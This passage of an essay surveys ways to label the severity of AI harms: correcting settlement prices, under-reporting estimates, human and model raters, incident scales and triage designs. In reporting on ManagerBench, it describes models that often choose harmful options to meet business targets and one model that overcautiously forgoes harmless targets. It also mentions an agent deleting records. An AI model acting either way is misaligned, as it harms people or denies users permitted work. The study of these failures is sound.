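Joseph Raz makes a more formal argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose someone can't say whether it is worse to lose years of family photographs or to have a company's website go down for 13 hours. If the two were equally bad, a 14-hour outage would be worse than losing the photographs. But the person may still be unable to say which is worse. In that case, the original two harms aren't equal and neither is worse, which Raz calls incommensurability. Numbers can't represent this, because if two numbers aren't equal, one is larger.

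An economist can answer that the person is merely unsure and would find the right ranking with more thought. That is plausible when the comparison is between photographs and outages, but less so when it is between a death and the collapse of a court system. A hospital or regulator with a limited budget also has to choose, whether or not the options share a scale. Anderson accepts that people must choose but denies that they need a common unit, since judges and legislators weigh unlike things every day and give reasons for their decisions.

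Raz's argument applies to more than money. A severity score from 0 to 6 also forces any two harms to be either equally bad or one worse than the other, and so does a reward model, because it outputs a single number.

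## Can price labels be corrected or replaced?

When a price is too low because the payer bore only part of the harm and might have escaped paying, the simplest correction is to divide by both factors:

estimated harm = price / (payer's share × chance of pursuit)

Suppose a company settles a claim for $90,000. If the claim covered 30% of the harm and had a 50% chance of succeeding, dividing the settlement by both figures gives an estimated harm of $600,000. But usually nobody knows these figures. If the share could be anything from 10% to 60% and the chance anything from 20% to 80%, the estimate ranges from about $188,000 to $4.5 million. If every case were this uncertain, a developer couldn't be sure that this harm was worse than one that settled for $4,000, or milder than one that settled for $2 million.

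If two settlements have the same share and the same chance, the correction multiplies both by the same number and doesn't change their order, so it isn't needed for ranking similar cases. When the correction is used to compare different kinds of harm, the result depends more on the assumptions than on the prices.

The direction of the correction also depends on the kind of price. A 50% chance of losing in court halves a settlement, so the developer should double a $90,000 settlement to $180,000. Under the standard theory of deterrence, a 50% chance of detection doubles a fine, so the developer should halve a $90,000 fine to $45,000. If customers report only half of their losses to an insurer, the payments need no change, but each recorded loss should count as two. A price of zero stays at zero under any of these corrections.

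### Payments that hit a limit

Dividing can't recover the part of a loss above a policy limit. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) describes the standard insurance method, Tobit regression, and applies it to AI subscriptions with usage limits. Tobit regression treats a $1 million payment under a $1 million limit as a loss of at least $1 million, whereas ordinary regression treats it as a loss of exactly $1 million. Tobit regression fits the curve that makes the recorded payments most likely. For a payment below the limit, it uses the probability of a loss of exactly that size, and for a payment at the limit, it uses the probability of a loss at least that large.

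*Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (2022) works this out for Pareto losses under a policy with a deductible and a limit. The best estimate of the tail exponent simplifies to:

α = number of payments below the limit / sum of ln(loss / deductible)

The sum covers every payment, with capped losses entered at the limit. An exercise in the open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) has ten payments that can be used to test the formula. The deductible is $5,000 and the policy covers losses up to $25,000. Eight losses fall between $7,000 and $20,000, and two reach the limit. Taken at face value, the losses average $15,100. The formula gives an α of about 0.78, low enough to make the average loss infinite. The 95% range for α is roughly 0.21 to 1.36. At the top of that range, the average loss is about $7,600, which is lower than the face-value average because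 it includes small losses that the deductible hides.

More payments would narrow the range, but they can't show whether losses above the limit follow the same curve as those below it. The developer also needs to know the limit for each record, and a public report of a payout may not include it.

Another common assumption is that how often customers claim is unrelated to how much they lose each time. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) tested this with simulated claims. A method that ignored a link between the two gave biased estimates of severity, whether or not the data were capped. When small losses were missing, its estimates of frequency were wrong too. A larger sample fixed neither problem. Frequency and severity could easily be linked for AI agents, since a business that runs an agent a million times a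 day probably has different failures from one that runs it twice.

Pairwise training can use capped payments with fewer assumptions. A loss of at least $1 million is worse than one of $600,000, so the developer can rank that pair. The developer only has to leave out pairs whose order is unknown, such as a loss of at least $1 million and one of $3 million.

### Harms that nobody reported

A city that relies on residents to report fallen trees has a similar problem to an insurer that relies on claims. If a neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the difference by using duplicate reports. The first report shows that an incident exists, and later ones show how readily people report it:

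reporting rate = number of later reports / total time observed after the first report

Suppose a city watches 100 incidents for 20 days each after the first report and receives 40 more reports. That is 40 reports over 2,000 incident-days, or 0.02 per incident per day. At that rate, an incident that lasted 50 days would have a 37% chance of never being reported. If all incidents lasted that long, the estimated total would be about 158, including the 100 on record.

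Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers in downtown Manhattan reported similar incidents at three times the rate of those in Queens. Reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes and more graduates, and for more hazardous incidents. If AI harms follow the same pattern, mild harms and harms to poorer people are more likely to go unreported.

The method needs independent reports at a steady rate and a database that keeps the duplicates. The search of X for AI scheming found duplicates, but some may have come from people repeating one another. A harm that no victim can detect produces no reports, so the method cannot estimate how often it occurs. The method estimates how many incidents are missing but not how severe they were.

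The correction is weaker without duplicates or other extra evidence. One common approach treats a recorded count as a minimum, but *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) points out that this approach can't measure how much is missing.

### Asking people

Human ratings don't need these corrections because people can consider harm that nobody paid for. For *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) had 25 people compare a harmful option with a safe one in scenarios where an AI manager could meet a business target by doing harm. On the 7-point scale, 1 meant that the harmful option was much worse for people and 4 meant no difference. The average rating was 2.9 when the harm fell on people and 4.0 when it fell on cheap objects such as furniture.

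This shows that people can tell an injury from a damaged chair, which is a minimal requirement for a severity measure. The scale also records only which option is worse, not how bad it is, so a bruise could score 1 if the other option hurts nobody.

Simhi and colleagues then excluded the kinds of harm that people had rated as mild. People's average rating for the rest was 2.14, and averages from eight model configurations ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. The researchers take this as evidence that models perceive harm much as people do, although averages can be close even when the ratings of individual cases are not.

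The models' ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. Qwen-3-8B rated the harmful options most severely but avoided them in only 7% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them least severely and avoided them in 96%. Both models are old, but developers still shouldn't assume a system will avoid causing severe harm just because it can recognise it.

Agreement on individual incidents is harder to get. In a June 2026 pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two expert reviewers rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score may be low partly because most incidents involve only a few kinds of harm. If nearly every rating is "negligible", two reviewers will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement.

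More raters would help. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we treat 0.31 as the reliability of one rater, we would need to average the ratings of about nine people to reach 0.8. The MIT tracker now has 1,600 incidents and 13 kinds of harm, so nine people would have to make 187,200 judgements in total. That would be expensive but possible, whereas averaging can't improve the label of an incident that has only one price. More raters wouldn't remove an error that they all share, such as one in the news report they all read.

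People seem to agree more easily about the kind of harm than about its extent. Two researchers coded 150 incidents for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on categories of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

### Asking a model

A model judge is much cheaper, and a written scale defines each score. Khursheed and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate answers for harm on a five-point scale, where 1 is negligible harm, 2 is petty wrongdoing that can be undone, 3 is serious non-violent crime or harm to identifiable people, 4 is enabling violence or large-scale harm, and 5 is catastrophe. The judge had to rate the harm an answer would enable, whatever the user had asked for.

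The scale suited the study, which counted a request as answered harmfully if the average score was at least 3. Confusing a 4 with a 5 wouldn't have changed that count, but it would matter a lot in a severity label. Instructions for one assault and a plan that could hurt thousands could both score 4.

More specific examples can narrow the range of harms that each severity level covers. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives its judge examples of scores of 1, 3 and 5 for each kind of medical advice. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1.

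In the MIT pilot, several models did at least as well as the two experts on harm severity, though the comparison somewhat favors the models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative compared the experts with each other, but compared the models with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion. Those ratings should contain less random error, so a model no better than one expert could still score above the experts' agreement of 0.31. The models also sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. Across all the pilot's classifications, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the experts' agreement on severity, so the most consistent model isn't necessarily the best judge.

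Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Rating the Raters* (2026) puts people and models on one scale for hate speech with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing:

log(chance of a score / chance of the score below) = hatefulness − question difficulty − rater's strictness − step between the scores

Every model had a lower strictness value than the median person, and models from the same company sometimes differed widely. If raters score some of the same cases, a developer can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it. Developers can rarely do this with prices, because two payers hardly ever price the same incident independently.

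The adjustment may not last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that providers changed models without notice and that a judge could become unavailable mid-study. It recommends publishing a judge's strictness as measured that week.

Feng and colleagues found that model judges overrated the severity of bug reports far more often than they underrated it. They explain that a judge can justify a high score with one plausible route to serious damage, but a low score requires evidence that no worse route exists, which reports seldom contain. This explanation probably applies to other harms too. One remedy is to ask for a range, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does by having a model give lower and upper bounds on the amount of harm. A vague report can then lead to a wide range instead of a high score. However, the paper compared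 the model with human raters only on whether incidents were relevant to a question, not on the bounds.

### Keeping harms separate

Incident scales can record deaths, rights and money without converting them to one unit. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a 29-item reporting form for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The form has separate items for the type of harm, effects on human rights, and quantities, including deaths, injuries, the number of people affected, economic losses and compensation.

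Listing losses and compensation separately is especially useful for price labels. If a few hundred reports of one kind of harm included both, a developer could calculate what share of the loss victims usually recover, instead of guessing. But only seven of the 29 items are compulsory, and these amounts aren't among them.

The form's single severity rating has a different problem, because it combines potential and actual harm in one list. The options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, where a hazard is something that could plausibly have led to harm. If a developer read the list as a ranking, a near miss that could have killed a thousand people would come below an incident that bruised one person.

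Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built an earlier system that separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, CSET's paper on the system, left severity to future versions. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between 2022 and 2024 and then stopped, so the system is now more useful as a list of harms than as a source of labels.

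The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of CSET's work, now uses a model to rate 13 kinds of harm on five levels. It recently added psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. These additions partly address a complaint in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that severity scales lacked adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. The same article says there is still no practical way to adjust a rating when the victims are especially vulnerable. The tracker also can't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs.

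Simon Mylius, who built the tool behind the tracker, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, says the levels are not meant to be equivalent across kinds of harm, so a level 3 for privacy need not be as bad as a level 3 for physical injury.

The definitions also have gaps. In a version of the scale that MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave to experts, level 4 covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. This should be easy to fix, and a fault in a written scale is at least visible, whereas a settlement amount doesn't show that the claimant had a weak bargaining position.

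### Giving prices a smaller role

These methods can be combined so that prices do only what they are good at. A triage system could work like this:

1. Record each kind of harm separately, and rate it on its own written scale.
2. Move an incident to the front if it involves a harm on a short priority list, such as a death.
3. Rank the other incidents by their highest rating in any category.
4. Use prices only to order incidents that have the same kind of harm, the same rating and the same source of price, such as one version of one bounty table.

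Ranking by the highest rating avoids adding levels together. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* ranks this way because its levels show only order, and it counts the kinds of harm present separately. *AI Harmonics* similarly argues for using only the order of severities. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and that financial loss is worse than inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. Even that order depends on the amount of each harm, since most people would rather have a bruise than lose their savings.

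The priority list overrides price, so an incident on the list ranks ahead of any incident off it, however large the monetary loss. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, look to other fields for rules of this kind. Under the World Health Organization's rules, for example, a country must report a single case of smallpox, whatever its cost. Naming particular harms works better than giving priority to all irreversible harms, because a general rule would rank the deletion of family photographs alongside deaths.

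A different design treats prices, human ratings and model ratings as noisy readings of one hidden severity:

reading = offset + sensitivity × hidden severity + error

If there are at least three signals and their errors are unrelated, the developer can estimate how closely each one follows severity without ever observing severity itself. For prices, the formula is:

(correlation of price with severity)² = r(price, people) × r(price, model) / r(people, model)

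Suppose prices have a correlation of 0.3 with both human and model ratings, which have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The estimated correlation with true severity is then 0.34 for prices and 0.89 for human ratings, so the ratings get most of the weight. But people and models may agree because they drew on the same alarming news story. If severity accounted for only half of that 0.8, the figures would be 0.47 for prices and 0.63 for human ratings. The data can't show which figures are right, because the calculation uses only the amount of agreement, not its cause.

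### One death in two designs

Suppose an AI system's mistake delays a patient's treatment, the patient dies, and the family settles for $300,000. Suppose also that an AI agent deletes a company's records, and an insurer pays the full loss of $5 million. The MIT FutureTech scale puts both harms on level 3, which includes one to 99 deaths and financial losses of $1 million to $100 million.

| | Patient's death | Deleted records |
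|---|---|---|
| Level of the recorded price | 2 | 3 |
| Highest level on the separate scales | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the two levels | 2.5 | 3 |
| On the priority list | yes | no |

A simple version of the hidden-severity design averages the two levels and ranks the deleted records above the death. Giving the price less weight wouldn't change the order, because the two incidents tie on the separate scales and any weight on the price lowers the death's score below 3. In the other design, the priority list ranks the death first, regardless of the settlement.

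If the deleted records had cost $5 billion, they would be on level 4, and the single death would still come first on the priority list. Some people would disagree with that order. In triage, a wrong order does little harm, because reviewers can look at the $5 billion loss an hour later.

A veto is harder to use in training. A system that could never take an action with any chance of causing a death couldn't give medical advice. The developer would have to allow some chance, such as one in a million, and choosing that number brings back part of the trade-off the veto was supposed to avoid. Too much caution also causes problems. In the *ManagerBench* cases where the only harm was to cheap objects, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the option that met the target just 13% of the time.

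Reports that the judge flags by mistake can also fill the front of the queue. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports involve a death, and the judge finds nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Reviewers would have to read about 209 flagged reports first, and about 4% of those would involve a death.

### Tests for a price label

Developers should test price labels on a sample of incidents rather than payments. A sample of payments leaves out every harm that nobody paid for, and price labels are least accurate for those harms.

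The most basic test of price labels is whether they agree with an independent measure of severity. For data loss, the measure could be the number of days victims needed to recover, and for injuries, a doctor's grading. CVSS would be a poor choice for software flaws because its scores are inconsistent. The sample also has to be large enough. A correlation of 0.5 in ten incidents has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.86, so the prices might have no relation to severity. With 200 incidents, the interval is about 0.39 to 0.60.

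A label should also stay the same when only the supply of reports or the law has changed. To check this, a developer can train one model on prices from before a change and another on prices from after it, then have both rank the same descriptions. Google's 2024 increase in rewards would be a good test case, because payments for flaws with the same severity grade more than tripled on average. If the rankings differ, the prices reflect the reward table as well as the flaws. Model judges need the same check whenever a provider updates them.

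The remaining test is whether the errors are equal for different groups of victims. The developer takes incidents with the same independently measured severity and compares their prices by income, race, age or country. Good overall agreement can't replace this comparison, because the overall correlation could still be fairly high if prices were accurate for 95% of victims and ten times too low for the other 5%. In the US health study, this comparison showed that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients.
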